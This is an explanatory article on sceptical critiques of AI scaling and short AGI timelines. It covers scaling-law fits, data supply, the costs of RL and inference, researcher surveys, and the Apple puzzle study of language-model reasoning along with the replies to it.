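# Sceptical critiques of scaling and of short timelines for generative AI and robotics

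## What do critics of scaling claim?

Scaling, in artificial intelligence, means improving a model by giving it more parameters, more training data or more computation. Since about 2020, some researchers and company heads have expected scaling to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do the full range of human intellectual work. Other researchers doubt this, for different reasons. Some think that larger models bring ever smaller gains, and some that language models lack an ability that no amount of text will supply. Others accept fast progress in software but expect robots, or the wider economy, to follow slowly. A person can hold any one of these views and reject the rest.

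### How the systems work

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Large models have hundreds of billions of them.

In pretraining, the first stage, engineers run the model over an enormous body of text. At each position, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, which is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for 0.01. The algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. Engineers don't write rules of grammar or facts about geography into this procedure, but the model learns whatever of them helps it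 predict. According to the AI news outlet Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, it is mechanically accurate to say that such systems only predict the next token, but they have had to build complex representations of language to do it as well as current models do. After training, developers freeze the parameters, so conversations don't change them.

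Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes next. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or a person scores them, and a training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce token sequences like the high-scoring ones. Mathematics and programming suit this well, because a computer can check the answer or run the code. Unlike pretraining, which rewards a model for continuing text as its human authors did, RL rewards it for completing the task.

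Inference scaling, also known as test-time compute, means using more computation when a model answers, without changing its parameters. Developers let the model reason at length before it answers, or they let it make many attempts and keep the best. If a model solves a problem one time in five and its attempts are independent, ten attempts will include a correct one about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). That is a big gain if something can identify the correct attempt. Developers also wrap the model in a harness, which is software that lets it run programs, keep notes and try again after a failure. In current usage, an "agent" is mostly a model plus a harness.

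A robot policy is also a learned function. Many times a second, it takes in the latest camera images, the joint angles and often a written instruction, and returns a movement, such as a new target for each joint or a small shift of the gripper. The motors carry this out, and the next readings partly reflect what the robot just did. Developers train policies on recordings of people steering the robot remotely (teleoperation), or by RL over very large numbers of trials in simulation and on real machines. In a newer design, the vision-language-action model, they start with a model pretrained on images and text and train it further to output movements.

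### How "scaling" came to mean more

The scaling hypothesis began with a measurement published by OpenAI researchers in 2020. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reported that prediction error fell smoothly, following a power law, as model size, data and training computation increased. Some of the trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. The computer scientist Rich Sutton had already given people a reason to trust such a curve with his "Bitter Lesson", which was that general methods using a lot of computation usually beat attempts to build in human thinking by hand. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University who is one of the best-known critics of the scaling hypothesis, traces much of the enthusiasm for scale to the OpenAI paper.

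But the 2020 result was about predicting words. The hypothesis adds that a model which predicts well enough will be able to do nearly everything else. Supporters said this fairly openly. A DeepMind team wrote in 2022 that scaling data, compute and parameters could produce an agent that handles many tasks and adapts to more with little extra data. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of agentic systems, lists that passage among the views opposed to its own. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, also at DeepMind, was blunter: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He went on to mention making models safer and more compute-efficient, so even his claim was not quite about size alone.

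Marcus had objected two months earlier in the Nautilus article *Deep learning is hitting a wall*. He argued that predicting words well is not the same as understanding, and that scaling laws are observed patterns that may stop holding, as Moore's law arguably did for computer chips.

"Scaling" has since taken on a broader meaning. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on possible routes from AGI to superintelligence, includes computation at test time. It also considers running many copies of one system, which might staff a large organisation without making any single copy more intelligent. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, names four drivers of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026): pretraining, RL, test-time compute and agent scaffolding (the harness). He had called agents "the next stage of scaling" in early 2025.

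Some headlines about scaling seem to contradict each other because they refer to different things. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100) convenes an expert panel every five years. According to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel found in November 2026 that scaling was running short of new, high-quality data and that computation for the leading models cost too much. The panel expects the next phase to rely on better algorithms and more compact models, which would also get "more time to reason". Transformer reported in the same year that there was little hard evidence that scaling would stop working any time soon. The panel was referring to ever more computation and data, while Transformer was judging finished models, whose abilities depend on everything that goes into building them. Todd would also count the panel's "more time to reason" as scaling.

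A critic can be right about pure scaling, meaning the enlargement of pretraining alone, and still be wrong about the wider programme. If bigger pretraining runs stopped improving models, but RL with a good harness produced AGI anyway, Marcus's complaint about "pure scaling" would hold and the laboratories would still have achieved their aim. However, if every new training method counts as scaling once it works, no result could be evidence against the scaling hypothesis.

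The gains from pretraining and RL are also hard to separate. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* that better pretraining makes every later step easier, because the model starts out more capable and needs to make fewer mistakes in order to learn. If he is right, some of the gains from RL are delayed gains from pretraining, and nobody outside a laboratory can tell from the finished product's score how much each contributed.

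Pure scaling has few open defenders left. Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) calls doubt about it "more or less consensus", though this is a journalist's impression, not a count. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that has given way to a new age of research "with big computers". In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus counts OpenAI's chief executive as a convert too. He quotes Altman betting that there is "another new architecture to find", which would improve on transformers, the design behind today's language models, as much as transformers improved on their predecessors. The quote supports a weaker claim than Marcus's headline, because Altman may well believe both that a better design exists and that the present one would reach the same results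 more slowly.

### Five claims and what would count against them

**Returns to scale diminish.** Marcus holds this, and so does the AI100 panel in its own way. There are two versions, and they can come apart. One is technical: each tenfold increase in pretraining buys less ability than the last. The other is economic: the gains continue, but data and money run out first. *From AGI to ASI* treats the economic version as perhaps the central question, since the inputs would have to grow through many more orders of magnitude. To refute the technical version, someone would have to keep the training recipe fixed, enlarge the run several times over, and find undiminished gains on useful tasks that were not in the training data. The economic version fails if developers keep finding data and customers keep covering the bill. (The formulas themselves, and what they predict, come later.)

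**Scale cannot supply some necessary ability.** The representative critic is Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that "just scaling up" large language models would not lead to human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He thinks they lack a world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict the results of its own actions. François Chollet, known for the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, thinks the gap is in handling problems that differ from the training examples. This kind of claim is testable only if the critic names the ability and the test beforehand. A language model built by the existing recipe would be evidence against the claim if it passed fresh tests of that ability under conditions that rule out memory of the answers. If the model passes only with long reasoning and a harness, the claim still holds for pure scaling but not for the wider programme.

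**General intelligence is further off than the laboratories say.** Marcus is among the critics who claim this. By contrast, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AGI could come as early as 2026, and Brockman puts OpenAI "70 to 80%" of the way there, with the rest to follow within a couple of years. A system that met the definition of AGI by the stated date would refute the critics, but definitions differ. Brockman means intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and he expects ability to remain uneven. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers revised, uses a standard of most economically valuable work at or above human level. Jensen Huang of Nvidia says that AGI has already arrived, but his example is an agent that builds one briefly viral app worth a billion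 dollars. By that standard, critics could be wrong about the date even if office work had not changed.

**Robots will lag behind language models.** Prominent proponents include the roboticists Rodney Brooks of MIT and Ken Goldberg of Berkeley. The claim is about speed and need not involve any barrier in principle. AAAI (2025), a report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, has a chapter on robots and other embodied systems that finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to human-level performance. Brooks sat on the panel. The chapter identifies the main challenge as coping with the realities of the world. The claim would be much weaker if robots began to do varied manual work reliably, in homes and workplaces they had never seen and with no human operator stepping in, within a year or two of language models doing comparably varied work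 on a screen. A polished demonstration in a familiar room would not be enough evidence against it.

**Adoption will lag behind capability.** The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are usually cited for this claim, describe AI as a "normal technology" that spreads through the economy only as fast as institutions adopt it, however fast laboratories improve it. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) borrow the phrase in *What are AI researchers worried about?* for the outlook they found among researchers, who mostly worry about how people will use AI. Large effects on output, employment or company returns soon after a jump in capability would count against the claim that adoption lags. The AI100 panel has so far found none in macroeconomic data or company returns, and its report concludes that AI is "not yet paying its way".

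Todd agrees with the panel that large effects on GDP and employment have not appeared, though he thinks nearly everyone underestimated the technology. He also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, whereas expert forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Evidently, AI companies' revenue can grow quickly while their customers' gains are still hard to find, so anyone testing this claim has to specify which of the two they are measuring.

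### What researchers answered

The survey that critics cite most often comes from the same AAAI report, published in March 2025. The association surveyed its community on the panel's 17 topics, and 475 people responded. About 20% were students. Two thirds gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research, and a little over half were in North America. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". O'Donovan and colleagues repeat this wording.

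That 76% is probably a share of only some of the 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31% answered those on embodied AI. The result may therefore rest on a couple of hundred people who cared enough about AGI to choose that topic. The sample also leans towards symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic. Of those asked, 61.8% said such techniques would have to make up at least half of a system for it to reach human-level reasoning. The leading laboratories build their models very differently.

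The wording matters more than the sample, I'd argue, for anyone who wants to use the figure.

"Current AI approaches" covers more than language models, so Fortune stretched the result a little by presenting it as support for LeCun's remark about language models. It is also unclear whether "scaling up" included RL and longer reasoning, which were only becoming prominent while the panel worked, between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The survey item gave no date, so the answers bear on whether scale is sufficient but not on how soon AGI might arrive by some other route.

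A later survey came closer to separating those questions. Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to the Romanian news site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The survey defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods suffice and 26.2% thought they might. The two surveys asked different questions of different samples, and 103 volunteers is a small number, so the difference between 76% and 52% does not show that researchers changed their minds.

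Of the same respondents, 22.3% think AGI already exists, 24.3% expect it within two years, and 19.4% expect it in three to five years. These groups total 66%, and 52.4% of respondents say a breakthrough is needed, so at least 18% of the sample, or about 19 people, must think both that current methods fall short and that AGI already exists or is at most five years away.

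## Do scaling laws predict diminishing returns?

Scaling laws have always predicted diminishing returns. The curve OpenAI published in 2020 looked like a straight line because both axes were logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplied the computation by the same factor. On ordinary axes, the loss drops steeply and then flattens out. The dispute is about how much the flattening matters, since customers pay for what a model can do rather than for a low loss.

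Part of the dispute is over what "diminishing returns" means. Gwern, in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, uses the phrase only for results that are worse than an extrapolation of the known power laws. By that definition, a laboratory that spends ten times as much and gets exactly the small gain it expected hasn't met diminishing returns, though an economist would say it has.

### The Chinchilla formula

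The most widely used scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted one equation to the results:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from its limited training data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer can work out which combination of size and data reaches a given loss with the least computation.

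Hoffmann and colleagues give exponents of about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Halving the parameter term therefore takes about 7.7 times as many parameters (2^(1/0.34)), and halving the data term takes about 12 times as much data (2^(1/0.28)). Computation is roughly proportional to the product of parameters and data, so halving both terms takes about 90 times as much computation. Halving them again takes about 8,000 times the original amount.

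These constants turned out to be slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) repeated the fit at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 training runs from a published chart, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. The published equation fitted these points badly, mostly because the data exponent had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28. The rest of the misfit came from fitting software that had stopped too early, as the original team later confirmed. The published constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues had built to test their findings, used 20.

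*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to training runs on C4, a dataset of web text, and forced the two exponents to be equal. The table shows how much growth each fit requires to halve both terms.

| Fit | a | b | Parameters | Data | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 0.34 | 0.28 | 7.7× | 12× | about 90× |
| The same, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 7.7× | 11× | about 88× |
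| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.3× | 6.7× | about 49× |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1× | 7.1× | about 51× |

The 90-fold figure is faithful to the original paper, then, but probably almost twice too high.

With the refitted constants, Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) has a predicted loss of about 1.97. The floor accounts for 1.82 of that, so scale can remove only about 0.16. Using 49 times the computation would lower the loss to about 1.90. The geometric mean of the probability the model gives to the correct next token would rise from 13.9% to 15.0%, and even a perfect predictor would reach only 16.2%. Each tenfold increase in computation removes about a third of the loss still above the floor, so three successive increases would lower the loss by roughly 0.053, 0.035 and 0.023.

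The paper also changed how developers allocated computation. OpenAI's 2020 paper had advised developers with ten times as much computation to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Their model, Chinchilla, used the same computation as the earlier Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data, and did better on a wide range of tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter because a and b are almost equal, so the amount of computation hardly affects it. But this ratio minimises only the computation used in training. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers often train a smaller model on far more text because it is cheaper to run.

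*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to smaller training runs and found that its predictions for larger ones got worse as the gap in computation widened. Poor tuning can also hide a real scaling law. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) saw no law when they tried 4 training configurations for each model size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. Researchers should therefore check that the models were well tuned before claiming that a scaling law has broken.

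### From lower loss to ability

The loss is an average over every token in a text, and few of those tokens depend on any one skill. A model can lower its average by getting better at names and punctuation without learning any arithmetic. A small improvement in the average can also be enough to make a model useful. If a task takes 100 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 37% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete 90%.

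Attempts to measure the link between a model's loss and its task scores have had mixed results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, moved erratically, showed no trend or got worse as the loss fell. Which of two training datasets looked better sometimes depended on whether the loss was measured on web pages or computer code.

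Apple researchers got much tidier curves in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and predicted scores on twelve benchmarks directly from training computation. In their formula, the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power of computation, which gives an S-shaped curve on many tasks. The average error was about two percentage points for runs up to 6.7 times larger than the ones they had fitted, though it was nearly six on a set of grade-school maths problems. The conditions were favourable, because they kept the training data and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed and left scores near chance out of the fit.

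Predicting ability may depend on keeping the training data fixed. The 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues relies on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have equal abilities, whatever their size or design, so long as they were trained on the same data. But laboratories change their data all the time. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces a fixed formula with a neural network trained to extend the score histories of published models. Across 66 tasks, the network's accuracy predictions had an average error of about two percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. This suggests that ability is more predictable than the 39% figure implies, but no single formula covers it.

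Training after pretraining further complicates the question. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from about 7,000 models to estimate the best scores that finished models can reach with a given amount of pretraining computation (*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*). On four of six benchmarks, these scores barely changed between one generation of open models and the next. On hard mathematics they kept rising, so developers were getting more mathematical skill from the same amount of pretraining computation. Better RL probably explains part of this rise, but better training data may also have helped.

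The floor E doesn't necessarily put a ceiling on ability, because the next word of a novel can stay unpredictable without limiting how well a model does algebra. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that each kind of task has its own ceiling, which depends on how far the prompt determines the answer. A model can write an entirely correct formal proof, but not a story that every reader will judge the same way. His survey of benchmarks roughly fits this. Where the leading models' scores have bunched together, the best are near-perfect in mathematics and usually well below the maximum in writing.

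### What the next improvement costs

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, argues that scaling has worked but has required an alarming amount of resources. He starts from the 2020 curve, on which loss is inversely proportional to computation raised to the power of only 0.05. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 therefore takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation.

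This doesn't contradict the figures of 49 and 90, which are for halving only the part of the loss above the floor, whereas Ord halves the whole loss. Under the Chinchilla formula, no amount of computation could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.97, because the floor is 1.82. Ord takes the way Hoffmann and colleagues' curve bends away from a power law as a sign of even worse scaling. But a floor alone would produce such a bend, and since the floor reflects the unpredictability of text, it's a bit unfair to blame the model for it.

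This objection doesn't undermine Ord's broader point that progress is impressive per year but poor per dollar. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much computation as the model before, and in most fields anyone who spent 70 times as much would expect a visible improvement. He doesn't conclude that the laboratories were foolish, because they had plenty of room to spend more and a system that could replace half of all human labour would justify enormous spending.

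Ord thinks RL is even less efficient than pretraining. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), he estimates that an hour of RL gives a model only between a thousandth and a millionth as much information to learn from as an hour of pretraining. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, whereas in RL the model may generate thousands of tokens before it gets a single right-or-wrong judgment, which carries at most one bit of information.

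In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's published benchmark charts to compare RL with inference scaling. He finds that matching the gain from 100 times more inference computation takes about 10,000 times more RL training. The online version, *How Well Does RL Scale*, extends the comparison to pretraining with what he calls an educated guess that matching the improvement from one GPT generation would take about a million times more RL training. The early gains were affordable because laboratories had spent so little on RL before, an advantage they can use only once.

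Future gains would then have to come mostly from longer reasoning. Ord (2025) attributes 82%, 63% and 92% of the improvement on three benchmarks to the extra inference that RL made possible. A company can spread the cost of training over all its users, but it pays for inference with every answer. Ord also suspects that the cost of running agents is growing faster than the length of the tasks they can do.

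Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data on RL are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. *From AGI to ASI* cites one estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year since 2023, and another that puts the factor at 13. If such rates continued, an answer that needed 100 times more inference would be back at its old price in about two to three years. This helps users who want today's abilities more than it helps laboratories, which keep moving on to tasks that take more computation. Some of the fall also comes from price competition, which can't go on for ever.

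Ord's explanation also has a gap. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much computation as pretraining, its curve would sit further to the right but have the same slope. The slope would be shallower only if RL became less efficient relative to pretraining as training went on. That may well happen, but RL's low yield of information per hour doesn't show that it does.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* makes the more practical objection that a single $100,000 query might solve a research problem that no $100 query could, and that someone would pay for that. Ord's figures are therefore better evidence of how widely people will use expensive reasoning than of what it can achieve at its best.

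Sara Hooker, who previously led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, doubts that computation predicts performance well. Her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) cites small models that beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B and Aya 23 8B, with 8 billion parameters each, outperform Falcon 180B and BLOOM 176B, and Hooker sees this as a systematic trend. She also complains, in a passage quoted by the blogger Dubach, that the demand for computation "marginalized academia from meaningfully participating in AI progress."

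Her comparison is good evidence against judging models by their number of parameters, but weaker evidence against judging them by training computation, because developers now train small models on so much text. By the 6ND rule, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes more computation than training Chinchilla did. Better data and methods have also made each unit of computation go further, so the size of a training run is a poor guide when comparing models from different years. Within one year, with the same data and methods, the larger run should still produce the better model.

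### The supply of text

If developers run out of new text, D stops growing and the term B/Dᵇ stops shrinking. Larger models would still reduce the parameter term, but the loss could not fall below the irreducible loss plus the fixed data term.

*Slowdown After 2028* estimates how close this limit might be. It considers a hypothetical training run in 2026 that uses 4 × 10²⁷ operations, nearly 7,000 times as many as Chinchilla's. At 20 tokens per parameter, the run would need about 115 trillion tokens. But many recent models use only a small fraction of their parameters on each token, and the estimate for these designs is 240 tokens per active parameter, which would raise the requirement to 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, the largest public archive of web pages, held roughly 240 trillion tokens before 2023, including low-quality text that would be filtered out.

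Developers can repeat text about five times and do nearly as well as with five times as much new text, and up to 15 repetitions still help somewhat. Two model families released in 2025, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, used 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens. Five passes over a dataset that size would amount to about 200 trillion tokens, half of what the hypothetical run would need.

Pure scaling does face a shortage of text, though it arrives gradually. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that models could generate more data by acting in simulations and in the real world, which would replace the shortage with a need for more computation. This is most plausible in fields like programming, where a computer can check the results. In history or law, a model that trains on its own unchecked output has no obvious way to find its mistakes.

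### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model yet, in February 2025. GPT-5 followed in August and was clearly more capable, but Epoch AI says it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If so, OpenAI had found a better use for its computing power than a larger pretraining run.

Critics can fairly cite GPT-4.5 as support for their view. On the simplest version of the scaling hypothesis, the way to beat it would have been to train a larger version of it. After the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later that year, Marcus declared in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* that the field now agreed with him. He cited prominent researchers who had changed their minds and companies that were seeing poor returns, but no loss curve that was worse than predicted.

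Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 can't show that pretraining had stopped working, because GPT-5 also had much more RL and longer reasoning. A fair test would compare GPT-5 with a model as large as GPT-4.5 that had the same later training. OpenAI may have judged that RL on a smaller model offered a better return per dollar in 2025. Returns to pretraining would then be diminishing in the ordinary sense, but more pretraining could still improve models.

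Outsiders can rarely check such guesses. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) looked at 27 closed systems and found no estimate of training computation for 19 of them, including all those from 2026.

### How progress can stay steady

The best reply to the pessimists is that finished models kept improving at a steady pace, even if returns on pretraining diminished. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that it can compare models that were not all tested on the same ones. The top score on the index rose by about 14 to 16 points a year from 2024 to September 2026.

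*Frontier Lag* (2026), which used a version of the index covering about 165 models, notes Epoch's warning that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks. Epoch runs some tests itself to reduce this problem. The size of a point also depends on the statistical method, and nobody knows whether a steady gain of fifteen points a year represents steady improvement in anything an employer would care about.

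Steady gains are compatible with diminishing returns because the inputs have grown exponentially. According to *From AGI to ASI*, the computation that a dollar buys has grown by about 1.5 times a year, and investment in hardware by about 2.5 times. Algorithmic efficiency has improved by about 3 times a year, so developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach the same result. (One newer estimate puts this at 6 times.) The three rates multiply to about 11, which the paper rounds down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute". If each tenfold increase adds a similar number of points to a capability index, the index rises in a straight line while investment in hardware grows exponentially.

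Better algorithms don't remove the diminishing returns. Ord points out that if gains required exponentially more computation before a threefold improvement in efficiency, they still do afterwards, though from a lower starting point. But efficiency has improved threefold every year for about a decade, which is itself exponential growth. While this continues, the poor returns per unit of computation are tolerable.

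The growth in spending is harder to sustain. At 2.5 times a year, investment grows almost a hundredfold in five years, and eventually money, chips or electricity will run short. A rough estimate of the effect assumes that the index's entire rise of 15 points a year comes from tenfold annual growth in effective compute. If investment stopped growing and the other two trends continued, effective compute would grow by 4.5 times a year, and the index would rise by about 10 points a year. If algorithms also stopped improving, the index would rise by less than 3 points a year.

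The 10-point figure may be too generous, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need computers. Lourie and colleagues (2026) note that experiments now cost developers more than the final training run does. A company with a flat budget would have to cut either its experiments or its final runs, so algorithmic progress would probably slow too. Automated AI research could offset this slowdown if models could find improvements with fewer experiments than people need.

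## Do language models reason, or only interpolate from their training data?

A scaling law predicts how well a model will do on new text of the same kind as its training text. It does not predict how well the model will do under distribution shift, when the cases it is given differ from those it was trained on. Gary Marcus has argued for more than two decades that neural networks fail on such cases.

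In this dispute, "interpolating" means answering a new case by blending the answers to similar cases from training. Marcus thinks reasoning also needs operations over variables. A rule like "copy x" doesn't depend on what x is, so it works even for values the learner has never seen.

### A network that never sees a final 1

In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus uses the example of a small network that learns to copy binary numbers. Say it has four input units and four output units, one for each digit. An engineer trains it only on the eight even numbers from 0000 to 1110, all of which end in 0, and it learns to copy them. When the engineer then enters 1111, the network answers 1110, though a person who had seen the same examples would probably answer 1111.

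This happens because the training algorithm changes each connection in proportion to the activity of the unit that sends the signal, multiplied by the error at the unit that receives it. The last input unit is always 0 during training, so this product is always 0 and the connections leaving that unit keep their random starting values. Every training example also pushes the last output unit towards 0, until it produces 0 for any input.

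The rules "copy the number" and "copy three digits, then write 0" fit all eight examples equally well, so the network made no error about its data. Marcus objects that it learned the rule a person wouldn't choose. The result also depends on the network's design. If the engineer makes all four digits share one set of connections, the network learns about 1s from the other positions and copies 1111 correctly. Marcus could fairly reply that the engineer has then built in an operation over variables.

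Transformers reuse the same parameters at every position in a text, so the example doesn't apply directly to language models. But more data may still widen the range of cases a model can handle without giving it the general rule. In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, Marcus lists outliers and generalisation among the problems he had expected to persist however much data developers added.

### Apple's puzzles

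This is hard to test on a large language model, since outsiders rarely know what its training data contained. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used puzzles that they could enlarge one step at a time without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves at size n | Accuracy collapsed at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs to another of three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | 8 discs (255 moves) |
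| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one gap | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless their own agent is there | 11 for 3 pairs, then roughly linear growth | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks from two stacks into one | Roughly linear growth | 30 blocks |

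The experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its extended thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying network. Some comparisons also included OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model got 25 attempts at each puzzle size, without tools, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator replayed the moves, and an attempt failed if it contained one illegal move.

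On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to roughly zero. As the reasoning models approached that size, they began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. This decline in reasoning length was largest in o3-mini.

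Tower of Hanoi with 10 discs takes 1,023 moves, and the first illegal move typically came at around move 100. But with 12 discs Claude sometimes went wrong before move 50, and in River Crossing with three pairs it made only about four moves before its first error. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains fewer worked examples of River Crossing, so the models had less to learn from. If so, familiarity would predict success better than the length of the solution does, which would fit Marcus's view well. The evidence is indirect, though, because they couldn't count the examples in the training data.

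The most striking result in "The Illusion of Thinking" is that putting the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt didn't improve models' accuracy. To move n discs, the algorithm moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. A model only had to apply this rule repeatedly and keep track of the discs, but its accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of discs as without the algorithm.

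Shojaee and colleagues got the same result with Checker Jumping, but that test is weaker than it appears because the pseudocode they supplied tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends. A model following it step by step still has to search for the solution.

### The replies

Within days, Lawsen (2025) published the first detailed rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credited the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of its objections is correct. The Apple team had marked models as failing River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution when the boat holds three people. The team's revised paper drops those cases but keeps the failures at three pairs, where a solution exists.

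The objection about output limits is only partly right. At about 10 tokens a move, a 12-disc Tower of Hanoi solution takes around 41,000 tokens and a 13-disc solution around 82,000, which is over the limit. Shojaee and colleagues also removed the towers above 12 discs. But an 8-disc solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit would not explain a failure at that size.

Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, but argues that models cut long answers short before reaching it. He cites an X user's rerun of the Hanoi test, in which a model described the pattern and added, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This could explain lists that end early, and perhaps the shorter reasoning, but it can't explain an illegal move near the start of a list.

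A small, steady error rate could produce a collapse this sharp. If a model got each move right 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would solve 73% of 5-disc towers, 28% of 7-disc towers, 8% of 8-disc towers and almost no 10-disc towers. Shojaee and colleagues respond that random sampling didn't cause the collapse, because DeepSeek-R1 collapsed slightly earlier, at 8 discs rather than 9, when they turned sampling off. That rules out random word choice, but a model can make systematic errors without it. The early errors on 12-disc towers are better evidence that the length of the solution wasn't the only problem.

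Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that would solve a 15-disc tower. They nearly always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. The Apple team replies that tools would defeat the purpose, much as a student can't pass a test of integration by using software. They also object, reasonably for this puzzle, that the standard program is probably in the training data. Still, anyone who needed all 32,767 moves would write a program, and a user mostly wants to know whether the system can get the answer.

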